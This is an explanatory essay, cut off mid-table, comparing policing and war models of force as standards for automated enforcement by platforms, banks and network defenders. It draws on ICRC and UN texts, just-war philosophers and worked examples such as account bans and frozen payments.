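# Should AI systems that enforce rules follow a policing model or a war model?

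## Automated enforcement and the two models

Banks, online platforms and network operators leave much of their rule enforcement to software. An enforcement system detects suspected rule-breaking and acts against the person or machine behind it, with little or no human input in each case. It may remove a post, suspend an account, hold a payment or cut a computer off from a network. In the European Union, platforms must give users reasons for their moderation decisions and file those reasons in a public register, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. The register's rolling six-month count is about 3.8 billion decisions, 43% of them fully automated.

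Most of these acts harm somebody, if only slightly, and some of the people harmed have broken no rule. A false positive occurs when a system flags an innocent person or act as a violation. Challenges under the EU's Digital Services Act overturned nearly 50 million platform decisions in two years, according to Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*. That count excludes mistakes nobody contested.

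The ethics and law of force offer two sets of limits on harming people to stop them. Under the policing model, which governs law enforcement, force is a last resort, the suspect's interests count, and the enforcer must answer for its actions. Under the war model, which governs combat, soldiers may attack legitimate targets without first trying milder means, and the limits mainly protect bystanders, meaning people harmed by enforcement who have no part in the threat. Philosophers disagree about why soldiers should have more latitude. It is also unclear which model, if either, suits software that freezes accounts.

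### From detection to action

Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes how the company enforces its rules on Facebook and Instagram posts. A machine-learning model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech. Depending on the prediction, a separate system deletes the post, demotes it so that fewer people see it, or sends it to a human reviewer. Such predictions are typically scores that estimate how likely a violation is, and the operator sets thresholds for action. The system acts alone on scores above a high threshold, sends those in a middle band to a person, and takes no action on those below it. Lowering the thresholds catches more violations but also produces more false positives.

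Some detection works by matching. Once reviewers have found that an image or video breaks the rules, software can find millions of copies of it. Near-copies are harder to classify. Meta gives the example of an image with a misleading health headline. A screenshot of that image, with a computer's menu bar across the top, is the same violation and should be removed. Another version looks almost identical, but two changed words make the headline true. Software often fails to detect such differences, which people notice easily. Meta acknowledges that an over-aggressive system would remove millions of harmless posts.

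A bank's fraud system scores payments and accounts. It might weigh the size of a transfer, the device used to order it, the age of the receiving account and how fast money leaves that account. Network defence software compares traffic with known attack patterns or with what is normal for that network. In both fields, the evidence is often a combination of weak signals. Meta (2026) gives an example from account security. Its software recognised a stolen account from a new login location, a changed password and an edited profile, each of which looks harmless to a reviewer on its own.

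The next step after scoring is to choose an action. For posts, the mildest is a label or warning screen. The EU's legal definition of content moderation, reproduced in Prighter's *General Provisions*, includes harsher ones: demotion, demonetisation (cutting off the income a post earns), disabling access, removal, and suspension or termination of the account. Meta combines such actions in a strike system, described in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation. A first strike usually brings only a warning. After further strikes, the user loses certain features, such as live broadcasting, and with enough strikes, Meta permanently disables the account. Strikes expire after a year. For a sufficiently grave violation, Meta can disable the account without going through these steps.

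Meta suspends Facebook accounts for increasing periods, but it told the Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for policy violations. On Instagram, it restricts live broadcasting, which is open only to users with more than 1,000 followers, and the next penalty is a permanent ban. The Board upheld the ban of a user who had posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it, but it objected to the "significant gulf in severity" between the two penalties. It suggested putting an account into read-only mode for a set period.

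A bank's fraud system can escalate from querying a payment with the customer to holding it for some hours, refusing it, freezing the account or closing it. A network defender can raise an alert for a human analyst, slow down suspicious traffic, block its source or isolate an infected machine. The most extreme response is counter-attack, or hacking back, which means acting on machines outside the defender's network that the attacker owns or uses.

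The amount of human review between an AI system's score and the resulting action varies, and accounts of it conflict. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta plans a phased move to "AI-first enforcement" while people keep the final decision on appeals against account disablement. Four months later, Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported that Meta's systems were deleting accounts by mistake and that the only way to appeal was often through more AI. The Oversight Board received more than 750 eligible public comments on its case, many from users who saw no sign of human oversight even on appeal. Those commenters chose to write in, so their comments cannot establish how common the experience is, but they do illustrate the harm a ban can cause. People described losing friends, customers and income, and many said Meta had banned them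 for child sexual exploitation content when they had never posted anything like it.

### Three cases

Three invented cases, one from each field, make the choice between the models concrete.

In the post case, a journalist who covers an armed extremist group posts a clip from one of its propaganda videos, with commentary, to show readers what the group is doing. The platform's software matches the clip to a video that reviewers have already condemned, and it suspends her account. The match is correct, but the suspension is a mistake because the software does not examine how she used the footage. Clio and the Contemporary's *From Counterterrorism to Content Moderation* (2026) traces Meta's moderation practices to counterterrorism policies adopted after September 11, 2001, and argues that they conflate legitimate political discourse with support for terrorism. Platforms also suspend political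 accounts often enough to matter. Ströbele Romero's *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (2026) describes Meta blocking organisations and individuals, often queer and progressive ones, without clear reasons. A week before the article appeared, the blocking of the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement against Donald Trump, had made headlines.

In the payment case, several transfers arrive in one person's account and leave within the hour. The bank's system scores the account as a likely conduit for fraud and freezes it, so the account holder cannot pay his rent. He may be a knowing accomplice, a dupe who believes he is processing payments for an employer, or an honest seller whose customers paid with stolen money. The pattern of transfers looks much the same whichever he is.

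In the router case, criminals have taken over a household's internet router through a flaw in its software. The router and thousands of others are flooding an online service with traffic to knock it offline. The family has not noticed. The service's defence system can filter the traffic or block the household's address. It could also access the router remotely and disable it, which would stop that part of the attack but leave the family without a connection.

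The journalist is innocent and poses no threat. The payee's role is unknown. The household is also innocent, but its router is doing damage, so it is hard to say whether the family are bystanders.

### The Red Cross comparison

The clearest legal statement of the two models comes from work on armed conflict rather than automated enforcement. In January 2012 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) brought 22 practitioners and academics from 16 countries to Geneva to discuss when armed forces should follow the rules of war and when they should follow the rules of police work. *The Use of Force in Armed Conflicts* (Gaggioli, 2013) reports on the meeting. Its "conduct of hostilities" paradigm is the war model, which comes from international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Its "law enforcement" paradigm is the policing model, which comes mainly from human rights law, above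 all the right to life. The report lists three main differences between them.

| | War model | Policing model |
|---|---|---|
| **Necessity** | The law presumes that force against a legitimate target is necessary. | Force must be a last resort, absolutely necessary for a legitimate aim such as self-defence or arrest. |
| **Proportionality** | Expected harm to civilians must not be excessive against the military advantage. The target's own life does not enter the balance. | The risk a person poses must justify the harm to that person as well as to bystanders. |
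| **Precaution** | Attackers take constant care to spare civilians. | Officers plan so as to avoid using force at all, as far as possible. |

In one of the meeting's case studies, the army learns that a rebel fighter in a civil war is asleep at home with his family, in territory the government controls. Under the war model, soldiers may attack him without first trying to arrest him, even if he is threatening nobody at the time, provided the likely harm to his family is not excessive. Under the policing model, they must arrest him if they can. The UN Human Rights Committee took the policing view of a similar operation in Colombia, where police waited at a house in Bogotá for suspected guerrillas and shot them. The committee found a violation of the right to life because the victims were unarmed and had received neither a warning nor a chance to surrender.

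Under status-based targeting, a sleeping fighter can be attacked because he belongs to an armed group. Conduct-based targeting, the rule in policing, allows action against people only because of what they are doing or about to do. The law of war uses both, since civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A bank acts on something close to status when it freezes every account linked to a known fraud ring, and on conduct when it stops one suspicious transfer.

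Under the war model, attackers must still distinguish fighters from civilians and may not strike indiscriminately. Some of the experts proposed that soldiers follow the war model and police the policing model, but most rejected this because soldiers sometimes do police work and police officers sometimes fight. By the same reasoning, a company cannot gain the war model's wider permissions merely by calling its fraud team a defence force.

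Gaggioli's report records a debate, while the ICRC published its own legal position in 2015. The two agree on the central contrast, that lethal force against lawful targets is a first resort in hostilities and a last resort in law enforcement. The ICRC's position adds a rule for doubt that matters a good deal for software working from scores. When soldiers cannot tell whether a person approaching a restricted area is a lawful target, they must presume that the person is protected and escalate step by step. The war model therefore allows lethal force as a first resort only after the target has been identified as lawful. Boddens Hosang (2017) observes in *The Effects of Paradigm Shifts* that, for political reasons, modern military operations usually demand far more restraint than the law of war does.

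### Necessity, proportionality, precaution and liability

Necessity requires that no less harmful option would serve well enough. The standard text for police is the United Nations' non-binding *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990). Under principle 4, officers must as far as possible try non-violent means first, and may use force only when milder steps have failed or offer no prospect of success. An officer therefore need not try a milder step that plainly would not work. *The general principles of use of force in law enforcement*, teaching material from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, adds that the force must serve a legitimate law enforcement purpose and must stop when the need has passed. Philosophers analyse necessity more exactly, because "well enough" leaves open how to weigh the harm an option does against its chance of success.

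Proportionality requires that the harm done not be too great for the harm it prevents. This test is separate from necessity, so an act can be necessary but disproportionate. UNODC gives the example of an escaping thief whom an officer can stop only by shooting. The shot is necessary because nothing milder would work, but it is unlawful because a theft does not justify a death. In policing, proportionality therefore limits force even when that means letting an offender escape.

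Precaution applies earlier, and requires those who plan an operation to make the need for force less likely to arise. The Basic Principles extend this to procurement. Under principle 2, governments should equip officers with "a range of means as broad as possible" so that they can vary the force they use. The Oversight Board's complaint about Instagram is similar. A moderator whose only tools are a restriction on live video and a permanent ban will sometimes choose the ban because nothing in between is available, and whoever designed the tools is at fault.

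Liability, which does not appear in the Red Cross table, is a term from the ethics of defence. A person is liable to a defensive harm if, because of what they have done, that harm would not wrong them. This differs from legal liability to pay damages, and from deserving punishment. If the payee knowingly moves stolen money, the bank does not wrong him by freezing the transfer, though it may wrong him if it also keeps his wages. If he is an honest seller, the freeze wrongs him or at least needs some other justification. Liability is always to a particular harm, so a person can be liable to a short hold on a payment but not to the loss of the account.

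The policing model also imposes duties on officers before and after they use force. Under principle 10, officers must identify themselves and give a clear warning before using firearms, with time for the person to heed it, unless a warning would create serious danger or be pointless. Principle 22 calls for serious incidents to be reported and reviewed, and principle 23 calls for those affected to have access to an independent process, including a judicial one.

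In the payment case, the war model would let the bank freeze the account as soon as it identified the payee as part of a fraud ring. Only harm to uninvolved people, such as a flatmate who depends on the payee's share of the rent, would count against the freeze. Under the policing model, the bank would first have to consider whether a query or a short hold would be enough. It would also have to weigh the payee's own hardship, even if he were guilty, and he would be entitled to seek an independent review.

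### Lesser harms and private enforcers

Both models were developed around states' use of lethal force. Gaggioli's report covers only "lethal or potentially lethal force", and principle 9 of the UN text is about when an officer may fire a gun. One question is whether standards written for killing also apply to lesser harms, such as having a post deleted.

The policing rules already cover some less serious harms. Principle 4 applies to force in general as well as firearms, and UNODC cites an American appeals court that applied proportionality to the use of a Taser. The UN human rights office's 2020 guidance on less lethal weapons, which Atlas of Torture quotes, subjects "any use of force" by police to necessity, proportionality and precaution. These examples all concern force against people. Gaggioli notes that when force is used against objects, human rights law turns from the right to life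 to other rights, such as property and private life, and the frozen account and the disabled router fit more naturally there. For speech, the Oversight Board judged Meta's ban by asking whether it was the "least intrusive means" of keeping the journalist safe, a necessity test drawn from the law of free expression. The terms used in policing evidently still apply to smaller harms, but it is less clear that they should apply as strictly, since a shooting is irreversible and a platform can restore an account within the hour.

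The war model is harder to apply to automated enforcement. Its legal form applies only in armed conflict, and the activity of a fraud ring or a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) does not normally qualify. Anyone who wants to use the model for software must therefore argue by moral analogy and explain why a permission that rests on the conditions of war should hold without them.

It is also unclear whether either set of standards applies to private companies. Human rights law formally binds only states, while the law of war binds states and organised armed groups, and a bank is neither. Some of the Geneva experts traced police standards to a social contract under which states keep order on their own territory, and it is doubtful that accepting a platform's terms of service creates anything comparable. The Oversight Board relies instead on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human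 Rights, which give companies a responsibility to respect rights without making them parties to the treaties. It is disputed whether a company can hold police-like authority, but it can do harm on a police-like scale without it. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, the company removes millions of posts and accounts every day, most of them automatically.

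## Why police are held to stricter limits than soldiers

Soldiers may ambush and kill enemy soldiers, but police officers may not do the same to offenders, however dangerous. Seumas Miller gives this as one example of soldiers' greater latitude in *Shooting to Kill* (2016). Philosophers explain the difference in three ways. Reductive individualists, such as Jeff McMahan and Helen Frowe, think the same moral principles of defensive harm apply to both jobs and only the circumstances differ. Miller thinks armies and police forces have different purposes, so their members have different duties. Traditionalists, who follow Michael Walzer, think war has its own moral rules.

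The disagreement matters for software. If soldiers have looser limits because of their circumstances, a bank or network operator in similar circumstances could claim something like them. But if those limits come from the army's role, or from war itself, a company doesn't gain them just because its opponent is dangerous enough.

All three camps are explaining a gap between standards, and practice does not always match those standards. In a student thesis, McBrien argues that American police face fewer constraints on force than the American military. Boddens Hosang observes that armies often operate under tighter limits than the law of war requires, which also suggests that the gap can be smaller in practice. The standards themselves still differ, so the difference between them still needs explaining.

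### One morality or two

Reductive individualists argue in four steps.

1. Only facts about individuals can justify harming someone: their rights, what they have done, and what will otherwise happen to them and to others. A uniform or a declaration of war adds nothing by itself.
2. The tests of liability, necessity and proportionality are therefore the same on a street and on a battlefield.
3. Soldiers and police officers usually face different threats, with different options and different information.
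4. The same tests give different answers when the facts differ, so soldiers may usually do more.

Similarly, a driver who follows the single rule of never going too fast to stop in time will drive more slowly in fog than in sunshine.

McMahan argues that people who fight for an unjust cause have no right to kill those who resist them, just as a burglar gains no right of self-defence when the householder reaches for a weapon. Whether an enemy soldier is a legitimate target therefore depends on what he is fighting for and what he contributes to the fight.

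Traditionalists reject the first premise in the case of war. Walzer, quoted by Miller, describes war as a relation between "political entities and their human instruments" rather than between persons. Soldiers on both sides act for their communities, seldom choose the war, and threaten each other. Traditionalists conclude that they have equal rights to attack one another and equal duties to spare civilians, whichever side is in the right. Philosophers call this the moral equality of combatants. It explains status-based targeting, in which a uniform is enough to make someone a target. It also separates war from policing, because an armed robber has no right to shoot back at a police officer.

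The traditional view is weak because it is hard to see how one country's decision to invade another could make the defending soldiers lose their right not to be attacked. Reductive individualists have a different problem. Some invaders want only territory or control of the government and would kill nobody if nobody resisted. Most people think a country may still fight them, but reductive individualists have trouble explaining why.

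*When war isn't self-defense* argues that if one morality covers both war and civilian life, private people could kill to protect the same interests that soldiers do. They could kill someone who merely stops another person from voting, or harmless campers who have wandered onto private land. Cécile Fabre, another reductive individualist, tries to avoid this result by distinguishing two kinds of just cause. A "wide" cause permits only non-lethal measures, and a "narrow" one arises if the other side answers those measures with lethal force. The essay finds no clear reason why that distinction should matter morally.

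A reductive individualist could reply instead that one person's lost vote is not worth a life, but the lost self-government of ten million people might be. This seems a stronger reply than Fabre's, though it depends on adding up many small losses until they justify a grave harm to one person. Platforms are tempted to add up losses in the same way. A spam campaign may waste a few seconds for each of a million users, but few people would accept that the total justifies destroying someone's livelihood.

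### Miller's account of the two institutions

Miller agrees with the individualists that people have rights before they have institutions, but he thinks institutions then create new rights and duties.

1. Everyone has a natural right of self-defence and a natural obligation to defend others.
2. Citizens also owe each other protection jointly. They meet this obligation through a division of labour, with police to protect them from one another and an army to protect them from outside forces.
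3. Each institution exists to provide a particular collective good, and the good it provides helps to fix the duties of its members. Some of these are duties that nobody had before.
4. The police exist to uphold laws that protect people's moral rights. Their characteristic act is the arrest, after which a court decides whether the suspect broke the law.
5. The army exists to provide external security, and its immediate purpose is to win wars. Killing enemy soldiers to reduce their number serves that purpose.
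6. Police officers and soldiers therefore have different permissions, and these would differ even if each faced an equally dangerous person.

He agrees with the individualists that police in a well-ordered state can usually arrest people without lethal force, whereas soldiers at the front often cannot survive without it. But he denies that this fully explains the stricter limits on police, because soldiers also attack when their own lives are not in danger.

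Miller also explains the difference by the circumstances surrounding each act. An encounter between an officer and a suspect is usually self-contained. The police hold a near-monopoly of force in their territory, and one escape does not put that at risk. In war, no authority has the power to enforce the law on both armies, and each shot is part of a long, unpredictable series of actions by many people. Miller describes a mortar squad destroying enemy guns while pilots provide air cover and infantry take the ground. None of these groups wins the battle alone, so nobody can tell whether one mortar round was necessary by looking only at the man it hit. He concludes that there is a presumption in favour of killing enemy soldiers during a war, even when they pose no imminent threat.

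Two further differences follow from the roles of police and soldiers. Soldiers have waived their right to decide for themselves when they are lawfully ordered to shoot or not to shoot, while police officers keep that right. Officers also should not risk the lives of innocent third parties, because protecting citizens is their main job and usually matters more than making an arrest. Soldiers may expose civilians to considerable risk when military necessity requires it.

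This account convincingly explains why people in certain jobs have extra duties. Miller notes that officers must put themselves in harm's way to arrest armed offenders, while ordinary citizens have no moral duty to do so. Ford reaches a similar conclusion in *Restraining Police Use of Lethal Force and the Moral Problem of Militarization*, arguing that because the police hold the state's monopoly on force, they are responsible for public safety and must go to greater lengths than other people to avoid killing.

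The account is less convincing about extra permissions. A community can divide labour among its own members, but an enemy conscript never agreed to the arrangement. If it is permissible to kill him, the reason must lie at least partly in the threat he helps to pose, which is a matter of circumstances. Miller does limit what an institution can authorise, and he denies that soldiers have any institutional obligation to fight wars of conquest. That limit shows that an institution's purpose must respect the rights of outsiders, and so cannot be the source of every permission against them. A bank that takes on the job of protecting its customers may owe them more care, but it gains no new rights over people who never dealt with it.

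David Killoren, reviewing *Shooting to Kill*, finds a different problem in the theory of self-defence that underlies Miller's institutional account. Under that theory, people who culpably pose a deadly threat suspend their right not to be killed by the person they are attacking, even if killing them is unnecessary. Killoren imagines a scrawny philosopher who attacks a professional boxer with his fists, intending to kill him, when the boxer could walk away. If the boxer kills the philosopher instead, the theory implies that he has not violated the philosopher's right to life. Miller can still condemn the killing, for example because the attacker's life has value or because a general permission would make violence spiral. Killoren replies that the boxer has also wronged the philosopher himself. If Killoren is right, part of the restraint in the policing model is owed to the suspect, and it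 does not depend on being a police officer.

### Three differences of circumstance

The philosopher Adam Gastineau argued in 2016 that three differences in circumstances justify holding police to stricter limits than soldiers: the threat, the means available, and what the agent can know.

A macro-threat, such as an invasion, endangers a whole community, while a micro-threat, such as a mugger, endangers particular people. Threats of either kind also vary in severity. These differences affect proportionality, because more harm can be proportionate when more is at stake. For example, more harm can be proportionate in stopping an armoured column that may capture a city than in arresting a mugger who is running away.

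But a macro-threat is usually made up of small contributions, and each contributor does not automatically bear responsibility for the whole. Miller imagines eighteenth-century sailors who steal the screws that hold their ship's planks together. No single theft sinks the ship, but enough of them will. He suggests that a law might hold every thief fully responsible for the deaths if no milder law would stop the sinkings. That argument depends on the sailors taking the screws themselves and on the law being public. The household in the router case did not join the attack and does not know about it, so the size of the botnet does little to determine what the family may have to bear.

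Police usually have more alternatives to lethal force than soldiers do. An officer can call for help, surround a house, or let a suspect go and return with a warrant, because the police control the territory and usually outnumber the people they are after. A soldier under fire cannot cross a field to arrest the enemy. The principle of necessity, which requires the least harmful means that will work, therefore usually requires police to make an arrest but allows soldiers in combat to shoot.

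The difference in knowledge is harder to assess. Police officers can often find out who a suspect is and what he has done, and a court can later correct some of their mistakes. Soldiers often have seconds to decide and cannot investigate enemy soldiers one by one, but a uniform or a position in an enemy trench is good evidence that someone belongs to the threat. Without evidence that reliable, being unable to investigate people is a reason not to attack them, and the ICRC's rule that soldiers must treat a person of doubtful status as protected reflects this.

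Gastineau holds that each of these differences breaks down in some cases, including transnational organised crime. A trafficking network can corrupt courts and control towns, which makes it look like a macro-threat even though fighting crime is police work. Its members may be as well armed as soldiers and live where no officer can safely arrest them. Investigators may also identify them mainly by their place in a network, much as an army identifies its enemy.

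Military situations can also lack the features that usually distinguish war from policing. Miller observes that states fight many wars in which their survival is not at stake. An army that controls a district can arrest a sleeping rebel there, as in the Geneva case study. A drone crew that has watched one house for weeks may know more about its target than a police officer knows about a driver he has just pulled over.

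Police can also act on the kind of second-hand evidence that soldiers use. In 2005, London officers shot Jean Charles de Menezes dead because they mistook him for a suicide bomber. Miller stresses that the officers who fired relied on colleagues' intelligence about who he was rather than on what they could see for themselves. The operation resembled war because the suspected threat was extremely grave and left very little time for milder means. Suspending an account because software has matched it to a known offender carries the same risk of mistaken identity, though with much milder consequences, since the part of the system that suspends the account has no evidence of its own.

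Where the three differences disappear, so does the justification for holding police to stricter limits than soldiers. Either police officers may then act more like soldiers, or soldiers must act more like police. A consistent reductive individualist would decide each case on its facts. An officer may shoot a trafficker who is about to kill and whom nobody can arrest, but soldiers should arrest a rebel who is asleep in a town the army controls.

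Deciding case by case is risky in practice because people who use force are poor judges of whether their own situation is exceptional. An officer who may switch to the soldier's rules whenever a threat seems grave enough will switch too often. This favours keeping fixed rules for each role, even if they suit some cases badly. The objection is stronger for software than for a single officer, because one mistaken threshold can cause thousands of people to be treated as exceptional before anyone notices.

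### A test: the boat strikes

A recent American campaign comes close to testing these explanations, because the government changed the label while the targets' conduct stayed much the same. The US military began striking boats it said were carrying drugs in September 2025, according to CBS News' *Latest U.S. strike on alleged drug boat in eastern Pacific kills 1*. *A list of US military strikes against alleged drug-carrying vessels* (Ceder and Sullivan, 2025) places the strikes in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. Before the campaign, the US Coast Guard usually stopped such boats and arrested their crews.

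*US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026) reports at least 249 people killed and 81 vessels destroyed as of 1 December 2026, or about three deaths per vessel. A strike on 30 November killed six people, according to *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026).

The Trump administration told Congress in October 2025 that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. If so, the war model applies, and the crews of the boats the U.S. has struck might be legitimate targets. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, replied that month that the strikes violated international human rights law, a position that treats them as police work. People also disagree about what to call the dead. *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* (Turse, 2026) counts them as civilians,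 which already implies that they were not lawful targets.

Gastineau's three differences give the strikes little support. A crew carrying cocaine attacks nobody. Defenders of the strikes can point out that drugs kill a great many people, which suggests a macro-threat, but that harm comes only after other people have sold the drugs and buyers have chosen to take them. The earlier arrests show that milder means than killing were available, even if some boats got through. The strikes also make it harder to know who was guilty, because they kill the people who could have answered the charge and may leave the cargo at the bottom of the sea. After an arrest, a court can establish whether there were drugs on board and which of the crew knew about them.

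Miller's account supports the same conclusion for a different reason. He defines war as a large-scale, continuing armed conflict between organised political groups, and he contrasts military combatants with Mafia "soldiers", who use lethal force for criminal purposes. Smugglers who work for profit are in the same category as the Mafia, whichever branch of government pursues them. A cartel that fought to take over a state might be different, since Miller accepts that a non-state group can be at war and treats ISIS as an example.

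Traditionalists would ask whether a war exists, because they allow far more once it does, but a government cannot make it true by announcing it. None of the three explanations therefore supports changing the rules based on the label alone. The best defence of the strikes would have to show, as a matter of fact, that the cartels are conducting an armed campaign against the United States, or that strikes can succeed and interception cannot. CBS News notes that critics dispute the effectiveness of the strikes as well as their legality.

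The same check works on any enforcement system. It changes only the name for the people the rules are enforced against, for example from "customers under review" to "hostile actors", and keeps the conduct, the available means and the evidence the same. If the permitted harm goes up, something other than the facts caused the increase.

### Three questions for an enforcement system

Police and soldiers work in different circumstances. To apply those differences to software, we can ask how serious and organised the threat is, what milder measures the system can take, and what information it has. The answers vary within each field, but the usual ones are fairly clear.

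| | Content moderation | Fraud blocking | Network defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threat** | Mostly harm to particular people, with some organised campaigns | Loss of money, often to organised rings | Anything from a nuisance to the loss of an essential service |
| **Milder means** | Labels, demotion, removing one post, temporary limits | Querying the customer, a short hold, refusing one transfer | Filtering, slowing or blocking traffic at the defender's own network |
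| **Knowledge** | What a post contains, but often not why someone posted it | How money moved, but often not what the account holder knew | Which traffic is harmful, but often not who controls the source |

Moderation is closest to policing. A single post can do serious harm, for instance by revealing where someone in hiding lives, and a platform then has good reason to remove it at once. Such a post is still a micro-threat, and removing it usually ends the platform's role in the harm. The journalist's suspension only harms her, and the platform could have avoided the mistake by reading the commentary she posted with the clip.

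Organised propaganda is a harder case because several hundred coordinated accounts can do damage that no single post does. Acting against the whole network may then be more reasonable than judging its posts one at a time. But coordination is something an account does, and merely following the other accounts or sharing their politics is not evidence of it.

Fraud blocking is a more mixed case because the loss can ruin a victim, and money that has left an account may be impossible to recover. If a bank waits a day for an explanation, it may have no effective mild measure left. This supports acting quickly, but not harshly. A hold of a few hours keeps the money in place while the bank asks where it came from. Freezing the whole account for weeks needs further justification, because the bank can learn within that time which of the three stories about the payee is true.

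Network defenders can face strong pressure to act first and investigate later. A flood of traffic may disable a hospital's systems in minutes, and some defenders regard organised cybercrime as a macro-threat. Defenders may also have better evidence of the immediate harm than a bank or a platform does, since they can measure the traffic as it arrives. But this evidence does not show that a family whose router is sending the traffic has done anything wrong.

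A network operator also has more reason for restraint than a soldier. A soldier often has to hit the enemy to stop an attack, whereas the operator can often discard hostile traffic before it reaches the service, without touching the machine that sent it. But a large enough flood can fill the connection before any filter at the operator's end can act, and the operator may then need help from the internet providers that carry the traffic. The case for disabling the household's router would begin to resemble the soldier's case for shooting only if those measures failed, and the family would still be innocent.

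Companies are most likely to cite scale in reply, since a bank cannot interview every customer its software flags and a platform cannot have a lawyer read every post. Scale does limit what they can know about each case, but it restricts human review more than it restricts mild measures. Software can send a million warnings or place a million short holds as easily as it can close a million accounts. It can therefore usually do something reversible before anyone investigates, whereas a soldier who cannot stop to ask questions may have no safe alternative to shooting.

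## Necessity: whether a milder measure would do

An enforcement system nearly always has a milder option than its harshest measure, but the milder option often works less well. Holding a payment for a day, for example, will let through some fraud that closing the account would have stopped. The usual rule, to use the least harmful means that works, doesn't settle such cases, because both measures work to some degree. In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2012) starts from that rule and revises it in response to a series of counterexamples.

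### From the simple rule to Lazar's definition

On the simple version, a defensive harm is necessary if the defender cannot stop the threat by doing less harm to the attacker. If he can save his life by either killing her or breaking her leg, he must break her leg.

This test counts only harm to the attacker. Suppose the defender can stop her by shooting her in the arm or the leg. The two wounds would be equally bad for her, but the leg shot might also hit a bystander, so he should obviously aim at the arm. One could reply that the leg shot is wrong because the risk to the bystander is disproportionate, not because the shot is unnecessary. Lazar answers by supposing that the defender is protecting nine other people as well as himself. Endangering one bystander to save ten people may well be proportionate, but the leg shot is still wrong because the arm shot would save all ten at less risk.

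So necessity has to count harm to everyone, though not equally. If all harm counted equally, and the arm wound were slightly worse for the attacker than the leg wound and the bystander's injury combined, the defender would have to injure the bystander to spare the attacker. Lazar therefore uses morally weighted harm, which counts harm to a bystander in full but gives less weight to harm to a liable person.

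His next three examples concern what the defender knows. In the first, a man shoots an attacker dead, unaware that a hidden button under his desk would have raised an impenetrable barrier between them. In the second, the defender shoots the attacker in the leg to spare her life but cuts an artery and kills her, when a bullet to the head would by a fluke have lodged in her skull without killing her. In the third, the defender throws a grenade when he could have fired a single shot, and by luck nobody dies. If all the facts count, the two shootings fail the necessity test and the grenade passes. Lazar asks instead what a reasonable person with the defender's evidence would have believed, which reverses all three verdicts. He points out that a bullet to some exact spot would almost always disable an attacker without killing her, so a test that used all the facts would condemn nearly every defensive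 killing.

Lazar leaves open what counts as available evidence, and this question matters a great deal for software. Unlike the man at the desk, who could not have known about the button, the platform could have read the journalist's commentary.

The last repair concerns the chance of success. Suppose the defender has a 0.9 chance of surviving if he shoots the attacker dead, and a 0.5 chance if he disarms her, which would only break her rib. Since either might work, a rule of least harm requires him to disarm her, and would do so even if that gave him only a 0.1 chance, so it gives his own life no weight. Lazar considers letting him first maximise his chance of survival, within the limits of proportionality, and then pick the least harmful option that does equally well. But if disarming her had a 0.85 chance of success, he could still kill her to improve his chance by 0.05. Changing "equally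 well" to "about equally well" would leave the same problem at the point where two chances no longer count as about equal.

Lazar gives up on thresholds and compares the options two at a time. On his final definition, a defensive harm is necessary if and only if it passes a comparison with every less harmful option the defender has. It passes if a reasonable person with the defender's evidence would judge that it reduces the risk to the threat's victims by enough to justify the additional morally weighted harm it risks.

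### Comparing options in pairs

Lazar writes each option as a pair, [harm inflicted, harm averted], with both numbers weighted morally and adjusted for risk. If the defender would break his own arm in the struggle, the injury reduces the harm averted.

If a milder option inflicts 10 units of harm to avert 10, and a harsher one inflicts 11 to avert 10, even the simple version rules out the harsher option, because it inflicts more harm without averting any more. If the harsher option instead inflicts 15 units to avert 14, it protects the victims better than the milder one, so the simple version can't decide between them. The harsher option still fails Lazar's test, because it inflicts five more units of harm to avert only four more. It would pass if it averted 15.

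Whether an option is necessary depends only on how it compares with milder ones, so several options can be "necessary" at once, although the word isn't normally used that way. For example, a harsh, effective measure and a milder, less effective one can both pass the test. The defender may then choose the harsh measure to protect himself as well as he can, or accept more risk and choose the one that harms the attacker less.

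A measure that passes the necessity test is normally proportionate as well, because that test compares it with every milder option, including doing nothing, and proportionality requires only the comparison with doing nothing. A proportionate measure can still be unnecessary if it is better than doing nothing but worse than another milder option.

The exception arises when the defender has no proportionate option. Lazar imagines a man standing on a pressure pad while an attacker is about to break his wrist. If the man keeps his foot down, a dart will kill the attacker. If he lifts it, another dart will put the attacker in hospital for a year. Lifting his foot passes the necessity test, because it protects his wrist just as well and does less harm, but a year in hospital is out of proportion to a broken wrist. Lazar thinks the man should lift his foot as the lesser evil, but doesn't call this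 justified self-defence. Enforcement software is hardly ever in this position, since it can leave a post up or let a payment through.

Lazar's definition departs from ordinary legal usage, in which shooting an escaping thief can be necessary but disproportionate. For Lazar the shot isn't necessary either, because the officer could let the thief go and an arrest for theft isn't worth a life. Uniacke's *In Defence of Necessity* (2023) argues for keeping necessity and proportionality separate. She treats necessity as mainly a factual matter of whether any force is needed and, if so, whether this much is. Suppose children are overheating in a locked car, and a passer-by has a screwdriver and someone else's valuable antique war club. The passer-by needs the club only if the screwdriver can't break toughened glass in time, which is a factual question. Whether the rescue is worth the antique is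 a question of value. If the passer-by also has a brick that would work as well, using the club is still proportionate but no longer necessary.

Uniacke's separation is useful because a bank's analysts can measure how much fraud a hold stops without deciding how bad it is for a customer to miss the rent. But the factual question of whether a hold is enough has no answer until somebody decides how much fraud the bank should aim to stop. A hold will stop most of the fraud that closing the account would stop, but the bank has to close the account to stop all of it. Uniacke accepts that calling a tool too unreliable is partly a value judgement. Enforcement measures almost always differ in how well they work, so that judgement decides most cases, and Lazar's comparison at least makes it explicit.

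### The payment case in numbers

Suppose the bank in the payment case can ask the payee to confirm what the transfers are for, hold the money for a day, or close his account. The numbers below are invented. The figures for harm done already account for the chance that the payee is an accomplice, whose losses would count for less.

| Measure | [harm done, harm averted] | Against the next milder option | Result |
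|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for confirmation | [1, 40] | 1 more done, 40 more averted | Passes |
| Hold for a day | [5, 70] | 4 more done, 30 more averted | Passes |
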